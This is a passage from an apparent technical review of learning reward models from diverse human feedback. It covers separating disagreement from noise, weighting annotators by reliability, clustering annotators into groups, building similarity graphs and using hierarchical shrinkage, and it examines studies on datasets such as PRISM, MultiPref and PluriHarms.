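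Under fairly mild conditions, one choice among three responses from each annotator is enough to tell lasting disagreement from noise. For example, suppose half the annotators score a long, a medium and a short answer 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them −2, 0 and 2. When asked to pick the best of the three, this population chooses the long answer 44% of the time, the medium 12% and the short 44%. If every annotator were indifferent, each answer would be chosen a third of the time. If annotators compared only two answers at a time, the divided and indifferent populations would both split evenly on every pair.

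Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from econometrics. It requires that features vary enough across responses and that people's preferences be unrelated to which responses they see. Many varied two-way choices from each person would also work, but the number needed per person grows with the number of parameters in the reward model, making this approach infeasible for a large model.

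*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a model in which scores follow a joint normal distribution across the population. Best-of-three choices can show whether people who like one response also tend to like another, which two-way choices cannot. The number of observations the method needs grows with the square of the number of responses, which is close to the minimum possible. This guarantee becomes very weak if people rarely give some particular ranking of three responses.

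In practice the gain from a third option may be modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated annotators with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and took one choice from each annotator. When annotators chose among three options instead of two, the method's accuracy in predicting preferences rose from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both opposite personalities. Accuracy for the remaining personality fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on plentiful data with the true personality labels reached 71% to 77%.

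Unlike the repeat test, the method also relies on a particular model of how each individual chooses. A third option can change how people see the other two, so if the medium answer gets few votes, that could mean either that there are two camps or that its presence made the extremes look better.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many answers in feedback data do not reflect a genuine preference. It draws on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. People may answer a question they have no opinion on out of politeness, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

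Researchers found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which a person gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One participant gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases involved no real preference and 14 involved a preference made up on the spot. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the counts do not show how common inconsistency is. They also reported 136 inconsistent pairs of ratings out of 683, but only 65 of the 136 involved identical responses. In the others, the person may have preferred one response to the other.

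Wording affected ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system would be. For three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing annotators with high inconsistency scores from PluriHarms flips the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The score measures how much a person's ratings vary within a theme such as privacy, relative to how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. It does not use repeated ratings of the same prompt. Someone who thinks some privacy requests are dangerous and others are harmless can therefore get a high score without contradicting themselves, which weakens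 the case for filtering.

The inconsistency score also correlates with opinion. Annotators in the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Filtering on this score therefore removes many of the more permissive annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the pattern as a bias in unstable judgments, but an equally plausible explanation is that permissive people draw finer distinctions between prompts. In a simulation with panels of five, keeping only the consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and keeping only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. At least some of these changes probably come from asking different people rather than from removing noise.

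They do not show whether filtering improves reward models. A developer who wants to filter annotators should do so by how consistently they answer identical items, and should first check whether the annotators who would be removed hold different views from those who would stay.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

Many researchers prefer to weight annotators instead of removing them. The standard approach dates from 1979, when the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the true answers and each observer's error rates together. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference data. They assume that each comparison has one hidden true answer, which can be A, B or a tie. Each annotator has a table of probabilities for giving each label when each answer is true. The fitting procedure alternates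 between two steps:

1. Given the current tables, it calculates how probable each answer is for every comparison.
2. Given those probabilities, it re-estimates each annotator's table from how often they gave each label.

An annotator's reliability is their average probability of giving the correct label. Training puts less weight on comparisons where reliable annotators disagree. At a typical setting, a comparison that splits equally reliable annotators 3–2 gets about 58% of the weight of a unanimous one.

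This is a sensible way to use careless annotators' work if there is one true answer. But suppose the split in the third row of the table above recurs over many comparisons, perhaps because 62.5% of people like short answers and the rest like long ones. The procedure would probably settle on the larger group's preference as the truth and conclude that the smaller group is right 10% of the time. Votes from people who are wrong 90% of the time count as evidence for the opposite answer, so a vote for B from someone in the smaller group multiplies the odds that the true answer is A by nine. Huang and colleagues say they do not mean the hidden answer as a single objective truth, but that doesn't change the calculation.

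When Llama-3-8B was trained on MultiPref by direct preference optimisation, the method raised its win rate from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The method also classified 29% of comparisons as ties, instead of 12%, and dropped them from training. Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreement in MultiPref to taste, and a single overall win rate cannot show whether the model now serves some people worse. HelpSteer2 has no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for a person. The reliability scores for that dataset may therefore not describe individuals.

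Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest using the type of task to decide whether disagreement is noise. Counting the words in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is error, but identifying sexist language draws on people's own experience and beliefs, so differing answers are part of the result. Most feedback on chatbots mixes the two. For example, an annotator may be wrong about a date in a response but have a legitimate preference for a shorter one.

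Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds, short sessions and pilot studies to reduce noise at the source. They also warn against rules so strict that agreement becomes meaningless. In one study of television violence, the single-minded pursuit of agreement led researchers to put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### A short protocol

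A developer can estimate the average $\tau$ for a topic with a fairly small study of 1,500 judgments. The developer draws 500 pairs of responses on that topic and shows each pair to two annotators, then to one of them again a few weeks later, when they are less likely to remember their choice. Each showing randomises the order of the responses, so that somebody who always clicks on the left one will look inconsistent. The identity for repeats holds for each pair, so it also holds for averages over pairs. To estimate the average $\tau$, the developer takes the rate at which the two annotators disagree, subtracts the rate at which one annotator's repeated choices differ, and doubles the result. With rates near 48% and 18%, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.11, or more if a few annotators make most of the judgments.

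A separate set of 500 judgments with a "no preference" button would be enough to estimate $\alpha$ to within about four percentage points. Annotators who press the button should say why, because $\alpha$ combines cases where the responses are equally good, impossible to compare or unclear.

Deciding what to do about an individual pair takes much more data. Suppose $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are both at least 0.1 from the thresholds in the rule of Saravanan and colleagues. To guarantee the right action for one pair with 95% probability, their worst-case bounds require about 15,300 repeats, 61,300 single forced choices and 960 judgments with an option to abstain. In the 48% and 18% example, 200 repeats and 200 single choices would estimate $\tau$ to within about 0.12. Even that is too many judgments to collect for more than a few important pairs, so most developers will have to work by topic.

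The simulations used thresholds of 0.15 for both quantities, but that number has no theoretical basis. Setting the thresholds by how much harm each mistake would do makes more sense. Where $\alpha$ is high, the prompts or instructions probably need work before anyone fits a model. Where both are low, complete pooling is reasonable. A high $\tau$ is a reason to consider group models, but it doesn't show that the groups a developer has labels for are the right ones, since people may disagree as much within those groups as between them.

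## Defining the groups and measuring how alike they are

A developer can group annotators by who they are (their country, language, age or politics), by the setting in which they answered (the topic, task or type of prompt), or by their answers. Grouping by attributes or settings is simple, and a developer who knows the same facts about a new user can place them in a group immediately. Grouping by answers can find differences that no attribute captures, but a new user has no group until they have given some answers.

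### Groups from attributes and settings

PRISM records both attributes and settings in unusual detail (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Participants first gave their age, gender, education, employment, religion, ethnicity and country. They also described their values in their own words, wrote instructions for an ideal AI and rated how much various AI behaviours mattered to them. Most then held six conversations with AI models: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. They wrote their own prompts, saw up to four models' answers and rated each on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. Anonymous IDs link each of the 68,371 ratings to the person who gave it.

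PRISM includes census-matched samples from Britain and the United States and roughly balanced ones from other regions, but it still skews White, Western and educated. All its participants speak English and take paid online studies, so a national group built from PRISM may differ a good deal from that country's population.

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) grouped PRISM data by conversation type as well as by age, gender, education and employment. They measured the margin, which is how much more probability a trained model gave to the response people preferred than to the one they rejected. With ordinary direct preference optimisation, education groups that supplied few comparisons tended to have smaller margins than the average, which the overall average did not show.

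Each participant held conversations of all three types, so a developer can compare settings using the same people. Comparing attribute groups in PRISM is harder because people chose their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues found that some topics were more common among certain groups, although every topic attracted a mix of people. If older participants asked about religion more often, for example, their reward model could differ from younger participants' because of the topics, even if both groups wanted the same kind of answer.

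### Groups from answers

Suppose the population contains $K$ hidden types of people. Type $k$ makes up a share $s_k$ of the population and has its own reward model with parameters $\theta_k$. Expectation–maximisation (EM) is the standard method for finding such types. It starts from a rough guess and alternates between two steps, much as the Dawid–Skene procedure alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating the annotators' error rates.

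1. In the expectation step, the procedure calculates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, given their answers. If $L_i(\theta_k)$ is the log loss of type $k$'s model on annotator $i$'s comparisons, this probability is

$$p_{ik} = \frac{s_k\, e^{-L_i(\theta_k)}}{\sum_{l} s_l\, e^{-L_i(\theta_l)}}.$$

2. In the maximisation step, it sets each share $s_k$ to the average of $p_{ik}$ over annotators and refits each model by minimising $\sum_i p_{ik} L_i(\theta_k)$. An annotator who has an 80% chance of belonging to a type therefore counts for 80% of their comparisons in that type's model.

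The two steps repeat until the estimates barely change. In an invented example, four annotators choose between long and short answers. The starting guess is two equally common types of annotator, one that chooses long answers 60% of the time and one that chooses them 40% of the time.

| Long answers chosen | Chance of being type 1, first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 96% | over 99% |
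| 7 of 10 | 84% | 97% |
| 2 of 10 | 8% | under 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 50% | 55% |

After the first round, the estimated rates move apart to 77% and 31%, which makes the second round more decisive. The last annotator has given too few answers to be classified. Their probability of being type 1 rises to 55% only because the procedure now estimates that type 1 is more common.

EM can settle on a poor solution, so developers usually run it from several starting points. It also returns $K$ types whether or not the annotators fall into $K$ groups. Before relying on the types, a developer should check that their models predict held-out comparisons better than a single pooled model does.

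A simpler version puts each annotator only in the group whose model fits them best. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) describes this method and tests a variant on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of people's choices between summaries of forum posts. The variant learns a short vector of numbers for each of 21 annotators, splits the annotators into two groups by how similar their vectors are, and fits a reward model to each group. The two models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for a single model and 50% for guessing.

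These gains are small, and the groups may reflect little more than noise. When the vectors had eight numbers each, the most similar pair of annotators had a similarity of 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1. But 21 annotators form 210 pairs, so even random vectors would produce, on average, about one pair with a similarity of at least 0.80.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) gives more encouraging results for simulated users. It uses a variant of EM to group 30 users who each label 50 or 100 short clips of simulated robots moving. When feedback is sparse, grouping users can serve them better overall than trying to identify each one individually.

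### What happens when unlike users share data

With EM, the developer has to choose the number of types. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, avoid this by linking pairs of users instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model with linear scores to each user's own comparisons, which gives an estimate $\hat\theta_u$.
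2. Calculate a margin of error $c_u$ for each estimate, based on the combination of features that the user's comparisons cover least well.
3. Link users $u$ and $v$ if

$$\lVert \hat\theta_u - \hat\theta_v \rVert < \gamma - a\,(c_u + c_v),$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest difference the developer will tolerate and $a \ge 1$ makes the rule more cautious.

4. Refit each user's model on their own comparisons together with those of everyone directly linked to them.

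Subtracting the margins of error means that two users are linked only if there is good evidence that they are alike. Users with few comparisons may stay unlinked even if their estimates are identical. This prevents many false matches, but the users with the least data, who would gain most from pooling, may get no help. The theoretical margins are also extremely wide. Under the paper's assumptions, with 768 features and 1,000 comparisons per user, two users can be linked only if $\gamma$ is larger than any difference that could exist between them. In practice, a developer has to tune the rule by experiment.

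The theory is more useful for showing what goes wrong when unlike users share data. If the comparisons cover all features well, the error has an upper bound proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}} + \gamma\sqrt{\eta},$$

where $N$ is the number of pooled comparisons and $\eta$ is the share that comes from users with different preferences. The first term is noise, and the second is bias. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 cuts the noise term by a factor of ten. But if a fifth of the data still comes from unlike users, the bias term stays at about $0.45\gamma$.

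Setting $\gamma$ below the smallest difference between the true groups removes the bias, but a developer rarely knows that difference. A low threshold also leaves more users ungrouped.

In an experiment with about 40 annotators from Reddit TL;DR, the method's shortfall from the best policy was 83% smaller than with complete pooling and 86% smaller than with separate fitting. Liu and colleagues derived the best policy from a model fitted to the full dataset because they had no direct measure of it. The experiment therefore tests how closely the method reproduces that model from less data, which is easier than predicting what people will choose next. With 40 simulated users in eight groups, the method's advantage over separate fitting was only about 3%.

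### Do attributes predict preferences?

Developers would have little need to find groups from answers if attributes predicted preferences well. Raj fitted a line for each PRISM participant to convert a shared model's scores into that person's ratings, then tested how well age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English predict those lines. After a correction for the number of tests, only gender still predicted the height of the line, meaning how generously a person rates in general, and it explained about 1.8% of the variance. No attribute reliably predicted the slope. Raj concludes that demographic groups cannot replace individual calibration.

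Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) seem to find the opposite in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The statistical model uses the odds of giving a higher rating, so these percentages presumably describe differences in those odds, not in points on the five-point scale.

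Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups and repeated this with seven base models. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' feedback. The gap between models trained on White and Black participants' feedback was about the same size. Models trained on women's feedback scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's.

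These differences are modest. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points compared with no training, while training on majority votes lowered it by 16. How the ratings were combined therefore mattered more than whether they came from men or women, although majority voting also left fewer examples to train on. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored all the outputs, and its scores for emotional awareness may match some groups' judgments better than others'.

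Both studies can be right, because an attribute can be a poor predictor of individuals' ratings and still shift a group's average. If men and women are equally numerous, 1.8% of the variance corresponds to a gap of about 0.27 standard deviations between their averages. In a randomly chosen pair of one man and one woman, the person from the more generous group will be the more generous rater only about 58% of the time. Yet with nearly 1,400 participants, the gap is about five times its standard error. Training a model on a group's feedback also averages over many people, which largely cancels out individual quirks and leaves the tendencies they share.

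The studies also measured different things. In Raj's analysis, two people who rank every response in the same order can have very different lines because one rates generously and the other harshly. His result is evidence about how people use a rating scale, but it doesn't show whether attributes predict which response they prefer. Ali and colleagues showed participants from all groups the same pool of responses, on a subject where gender was likely to matter. In PRISM, people wrote their own prompts on many subjects, which makes a difference between groups harder to detect.

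Even where attributes matter, a group's average describes many of its members poorly. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group and found Krippendorff's alpha values from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Countries are just as mixed. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or secular reason. In every country, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but a substantial number leaned clearly one way or the other. A separate model for each country would miss most of this variation.

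### Building the similarity graph

Once the groups are defined, the developer sets the weights $w_{gh}$ in the similarity graph to specify how alike each pair is. For an ordered attribute such as age, the natural graph is a chain linking each age band to the next. Suppose there are six bands, and the score gap between two responses changes by one point from the youngest to the oldest. If it changes by 0.2 at each of the five links, the squared differences add up to 0.2. If the whole change comes at one link, they add up to 1, so the penalty is five times as large. Using a chain therefore assumes that preferences change gradually with age. Ali and colleagues found that people aged 51 to 60 rated responses as less helpful than the youngest participants did. If that difference is specific to the 51 to 60 band, a chain will spread some of it to the bands on either side.

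Unordered attributes such as country leave more choice about which groups to link. Among the five countries in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, linking countries that share a land border would join France to Italy and, through French Guiana, to Brazil. Linking countries whose main languages descend from Latin would also join Italy to Brazil. Linking countries that use English would join only the United States and India. Depending on the graph, the Brazilian model would be linked to the French model, to both the French and Italian models, or to none. People in countries linked by borders or language may still want different things from a chatbot.

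Surveys offer evidence that is closer to the question. A developer can average each group's answers, measure the distance $d_{gh}$ between two groups' averages and set

$$w_{gh} = e^{-d_{gh}^2/2b^2},$$

where $b$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. With $b = 1$, groups one unit apart get a weight of 0.61 and groups two units apart get 0.14. But general attitudes may be a poor guide to particular choices. In PRISM, what people said beforehand mattered to them correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a response.

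### Agreement on shared items

The most direct evidence comes from having members of both groups judge the same responses. Raw agreement between groups is misleading, however, because a divided group will disagree often with everyone, including its own members. Let $D_{gh}$ be the chance that a random member of $g$ and a random member of $h$ make different choices on an item, and let $D_{gg}$ and $D_{hh}$ be the chances that two different members of the same group do. If $p_g$ and $p_h$ are the shares of each group that choose response A, then

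$$D_{gh} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_{gg} + D_{hh}) = (p_g - p_h)^2.$$

Say one group chooses A 60% of the time and the other 45%. People from different groups disagree 51% of the time, and people from the same group 48.75% of the time on average. The difference between these disagreement rates is 0.0225, the square of the 0.15 gap between the groups' shares choosing A. With five people from each group, the estimate of each share has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so a developer needs to average the difference in disagreement rates over many items.

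Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared crowd workers with screened experts on MultiPref, where two people from each pool judged every pair of responses. On the 2,885 items where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the pools chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Random variation could produce a similar figure even if experts and crowd workers wanted the same things. If all four annotators came from a single population that split 80–20 on every item, the two pairs would choose opposite winners on 11% of such items. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other half the time. Comparing disagreement within and between the pools, as in the formula above, would better test whether they differ.

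Jha could not include PRISM because each conversation had only one participant and no two people rated the same item. A developer can use PRISM to build groups from attributes, settings or fitted models, but not to measure agreement directly.

Community Alignment, the dataset Zhang and colleagues released, does allow this. It contains 233,319 comparisons from people in the five countries they surveyed, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses. Many annotators contributed several conversations, and 44% of the annotations include a written explanation, which can help a developer see why two groups disagree.

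Shared items can still make groups look too similar if the responses hardly differ. For example, when a user tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss, some people would want it to mention their faith, and others would prefer secular comfort. If every response is secular, the comparisons can't show this difference, and the two groups may appear to agree. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from 21 models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned towards traditional values. Asking for four responses that represented diverse values raised this to 60%, and Zhang's team used this approach to collect the Community Alignment dataset. Standard training methods failed to learn such preferences from PRISM, whose responses were sampled independently.

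### Combining attributes and checking the links

Developers often want to cross attributes, for example by making a group for every combination of five countries and six age bands. A common graph for these 30 groups links neighbouring age bands within each country, and the same age band across countries that the developer considers alike. French people in their thirties might then be linked to French people in their forties and to Italians in their thirties. The relative weights of these two kinds of link determine whether a small group's model depends more on other age bands in its country or on the same age band abroad. Crossing many attributes makes the groups tiny. Six attributes with three levels each produce 729 groups, or about two PRISM participants per group.

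Every link is an assumption that the data may contradict. Suppose a developer links nurses to doctors, and each group supplies 400 comparisons between a direct medical answer and a cautious one. Nurses choose the direct answer 40% of the time and doctors choose it 60% of the time. The score gaps are about −0.41 and 0.41, which differ by 5.6 standard errors, so the developer should weaken or remove the link, at least for medical questions. With only 20 comparisons from each group, the same difference would be 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. A link has the most influence on small groups, where a wrong link is also hardest to detect.

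Setting the weights using the same comparisons that train the group models is risky, because two small groups that look alike by chance would get a strong link, which would then pull their models even closer together. A developer can avoid this by measuring similarity on a separate set of items.

### Networks that describe who was reached

Some networks of annotators are not based on similarity. *Graph-Preference Learning*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, covers feedback from people connected through social, institutional, geographic or online networks. Well-connected communities are easier to reach, so they supply more of the feedback and have more influence on the model. The method uses the network to weight each person's feedback to better reflect a chosen target population. In experiments with simulated networks and language-model preference data, it recovered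 the target population's preferences more accurately and reduced differences in performance between language groups.

A link in such a network helps explain why two people are both in the sample. They may still have opposite preferences, in which case using the link in a smoothness penalty would make their models more similar than they should be. Tomlinson and Benson used friendships as evidence of similarity, which worked for predicting app installations but not app use. A developer may need two networks, one to correct for who was easy to reach within each group and another to decide which groups should share data.

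## Pulling each group's estimate toward a common mean

A similarity graph takes judgement to build, and a wrong link can make a group's model worse. A simpler form of partial pooling pulls every group's estimate toward the same average, without a graph. Statisticians call the underlying model hierarchical because it describes both how groups vary within a population and how choices vary within a group.

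### The shrinkage weight

Take a single number for each group $g$, such as the score gap $\theta_g$ between a direct medical answer and a cautious one. Separate fitting gives an estimate $\hat\theta_g$ of this gap. The hierarchical model assumes

$$\theta_g \sim N(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad \hat\theta_g \mid \theta_g \sim N(\theta_g, V_g).$$

In words, the groups' true gaps are spread around a common mean $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$, and each estimate misses the true gap by a random error with variance $V_g$. This second variance falls as the group supplies more comparisons. Given the data, the most probable value of $\theta_g$ is the one that minimises

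$$\frac{(\hat\theta_g - \theta_g)^2}{2V_g} + \frac{(\theta_g - \mu)^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the final estimate

$$\tilde\theta_g = \omega_g\,\hat\theta_g + (1-\omega_g)\,\mu, \qquad \omega_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_g}.$$

The shrinkage weight $\omega_g$ is the share of the final estimate that comes from the group's own data. It is close to 1 when the group has plenty of data or groups differ a lot, and close to 0 when the data are noisy and groups are similar.

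Suppose the common mean is 0.8, $\tau^2$ is 0.25 and a group's own estimate is 2.0. If $V = 4/n$ for $n$ comparisons, the result depends on the group's size as follows.

| Comparisons | Error of separate fitting ($V$) | Shrinkage weight | Final estimate | Error with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.010 | 0.96 | 1.95 | 0.0096 |
| 40 | 0.100 | 0.71 | 1.66 | 0.071 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 0.167 |

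The errors are expected squared errors, averaged over all the groups the model could produce. Using the common mean for every group would give an error of 0.25, so shrinkage beats both extremes in every row. It can still do worse for a group far from the mean.

The rule $V = 4/n$ assumes that choices are nearly even. At a gap of 2.0, a group picks the same response 88% of the time. These choices carry less information, so $V$ is closer to $9.5/n$. The estimate for the group with eight comparisons would then be about 1.0 instead of 1.20.

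Very small groups cause a worse problem. A group whose true gap is 2.0 has a 36% chance of picking the same response in all eight comparisons, in which case separate fitting gives an infinite estimate. Developers can avoid this by fitting all the groups at once, minimising

$$\sum_g L_g(\theta_g) + \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_g \lVert\theta_g - \mu\rVert^2.$$

In this version, a group that makes the same choice all eight times gets an estimate of 1.25. The formula also works when $\theta_g$ is a vector of reward-model parameters. It is equivalent to a smoothness penalty on a graph that links every group to a common centre.

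*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) illustrates the risks of omitting shrinkage. It ranks chatbots separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. With Bradley–Terry fits, the average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04, and 57% of users' rankings were statistically indistinguishable from a random order. With Elo, the rating system used in chess, the average correlation was 0.43. The paper interprets the Bradley–Terry result as evidence that individual preferences diverge sharply from the consensus, but noisy fits to small samples would also produce correlations near zero. Elo ratings start equal and move a little after each comparison, which limits the noise much as shrinkage does.

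### Estimating how much groups differ

The variance $\tau^2$ measures how much the groups' score gaps differ. It is separate from the lasting disagreement $\tau$ that repeated questions reveal, which measures how much individual people differ over one pair of responses. If every group contained the same mix of people who always choose A and people who always choose B, lasting disagreement would be high and $\tau^2$ would be zero.

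A developer can estimate $\tau^2$ from the separate fits. Their estimates vary partly because the groups differ and partly because of noise, so the expected variance of the estimates is $\tau^2$ plus the average of the $V_g$. If $S^2$ is the variance observed across groups and $\bar V$ is the average noise, then

$$\hat\tau^2 = \max(0,\; S^2 - \bar V).$$

Suppose six groups with 40 comparisons each have estimates of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5. Their variance is 0.264 and the noise variance is 0.1, so $\hat\tau^2$ is 0.164 and each group's own data get a weight of 0.62. If the same estimates came from only eight comparisons per group, the noise variance would be 0.5. The estimates would then vary less than expected from noise alone, so $\hat\tau^2$ would be zero and the method would give all six groups the same estimate. This could easily happen even if the groups really differed.

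Six groups are too few to estimate a variance well. Even with 40 comparisons per group, the 95% confidence interval for $\tau^2$ runs from almost zero to about 1.5, which corresponds to weights from 0.03 to 0.94. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, explains that data can never rule out a between-group variance of zero, and that no unbiased estimator of this variance is always nonnegative. He gives $\tau$ a prior distribution and averages over its plausible values, so that the results don't depend on a single bad estimate.

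The choice of prior then matters. For a small number of groups, Gelman recommends a half-t distribution, which favours moderate values of $\tau$ but allows large ones. With four or five groups, a uniform prior tends to overestimate $\tau$ and so shrinks the group estimates too little, and with one or two it doesn't shrink them. He warns against the inverse-gamma prior, then a popular default that was supposed to be neutral. That prior strongly constrained the answer in his example, a comparison of coaching programmes for an American school test in eight schools.

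With many groups, moderate errors in $\tau^2$ do little harm, because the expected error changes little near the best weight. In the table's eight-comparison row, using half the correct $\tau^2$ would raise the error only from 0.167 to 0.18. In Raj's simulation of data like PRISM's, estimating $\tau^2$ instead of knowing its true value raised the expected squared error by about 4% with 100 raters and 0.2% with 1,394.

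The developer also has to estimate the common mean. Raj weights each rater's estimate by $1/V$. Applied to groups, this would give a group with 2,000 comparisons 100 times the weight of a group with 20. When group sizes are very unequal, weighting by $1/V$ in effect pulls small groups toward the largest one. The hierarchical model implies weights of $1/(\tau^2+V)$ instead, because even a large group is only one draw from the population of groups. With $\tau^2 = 0.25$, the larger group would get less than twice the weight of the smaller one.

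### Calibrating individual raters

Raj's method, PEBS, applies the shrinkage formula to the lines that convert a shared model's scores into each person's ratings. It has four steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's comparisons. Raj fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on PRISM, and it correctly predicted 64% of the choices of people outside the training data.
2. For each rater $j$, fit a line $a_j \times \text{score} + b_j$. The slope $a_j$ is how strongly the ratings respond to the score, and the offset $b_j$ is how generously the person rates in general.
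3. Estimate how much the true slopes vary between raters by subtracting the noise from the observed variance, and do the same for the offsets.
4. Pull each slope and each offset toward its average across raters, using the shrinkage weight.

On PRISM, the raters' true offsets had an estimated standard deviation of about 11 points on the 100-point scale, and individual ratings scattered around the predictions by 23.5 points. A rater's own offset therefore gets a weight of about 0.56 with six ratings and about 0.91 with 50.

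Shrinkage reduced the typical error on held-back ratings from 25.52 points with one shared line to 23.33, a drop of 8.6%. Predictions improved for 72% of raters and worsened for 28%.

If a rater's slope is positive, PEBS cannot change which of two responses it predicts they will prefer. Only one of the 1,394 raters ended up with a negative slope, and it was close to zero.

Most of the gain also has little to do with preferences. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, and Raj found that this part of the gain remains even when he shuffles the reward model's scores so that they carry no information about the responses. It comes from learning who rates generously and who rates harshly. Adding the slopes, which need a meaningful score, contributed about one percentage point. An offset helps compare one person's 70 with another's, but like any constant added to every score, it cancels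 out of the Bradley–Terry model and doesn't affect a policy trained for that rater.

The gains were smaller in stricter tests. When Raj trained on each person's earlier ratings and tested on later ones, shrinkage reduced the error by 7.6%. When he held back whole conversations, the reduction was 5.9%, compared with 8.1% for P-GenRM, a method that sorts users into learned types. PEBS also needs about five ratings per person. With three, it did worse than the shared line, probably because the shrinkage weights can't be estimated reliably from so little data. The correct weight should never do worse on average. Separate lines needed 20 ratings to break even.

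Raj tested whether the method transfers to other base models on HelpSteer2. This dataset has no annotator identities, so he treated its five quality scores, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters. When he trained the reward models to predict coherence, PEBS reduced the error in coherence scores by 42% on Phi-3-medium but increased it by 171% on Llama-3-8B and 110% on Yi-1.5-34B. The result on Mistral-Small was inconclusive. In the two failures, the reward model gave nearly the same score to everything, which may be why the fitted lines were poor. When he trained the models on verbosity instead, the coherence error fell by about 42% on all four. With real raters, the gains held for three base models on both PRISM and PluriHarms. The failures are a reason to check that a reward model's scores vary before calibrating them, but they are weak evidence about pooling ratings from different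 people.

A more relevant failure occurred on MultiPref, where annotators choose between responses on a five-point scale. Raj derived a formula that uses a small pilot to forecast the gain. It was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets of numerical ratings, but on MultiPref it forecast a gain of 18% when the actual gain was 0.5%. He attributes this error to the model's normal distributions, which don't suit such coarse answers. Since reward models usually learn from choices, building the choices directly into the hierarchical model is safer.

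### Group effects on choices

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) pull each group's estimate toward a common mean in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, which describes HUMAINE, a study by the research-recruitment company Prolific. They asked 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to talk to two anonymous chatbots at once, on a topic of their choice, and then pick the better one or declare a tie. HUMAINE compares 28 chatbots rather than individual responses, but the same statistical model would work for responses.

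Each chatbot $i$ has an overall skill $\theta_i$, plus an adjustment for each age group, ethnic group and political affiliation. Let $u_i$ be the sum of the three adjustments that apply to a participant. Chatbot $i$'s advantage over chatbot $j$ for that participant is

$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt 3}\,(u_i - u_j),$$

and the probabilities of the three outcomes are

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \quad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \quad P(j \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu.$$

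The Bradley–Terry–Davidson model extends Bradley–Terry to allow ties, and $\nu$ sets how common they are. If $\nu$ is 0.22, two equally good chatbots tie 10% of the time. If one has an advantage of 0.5 instead, it wins 67% of the time, ties 9% and loses 24%.

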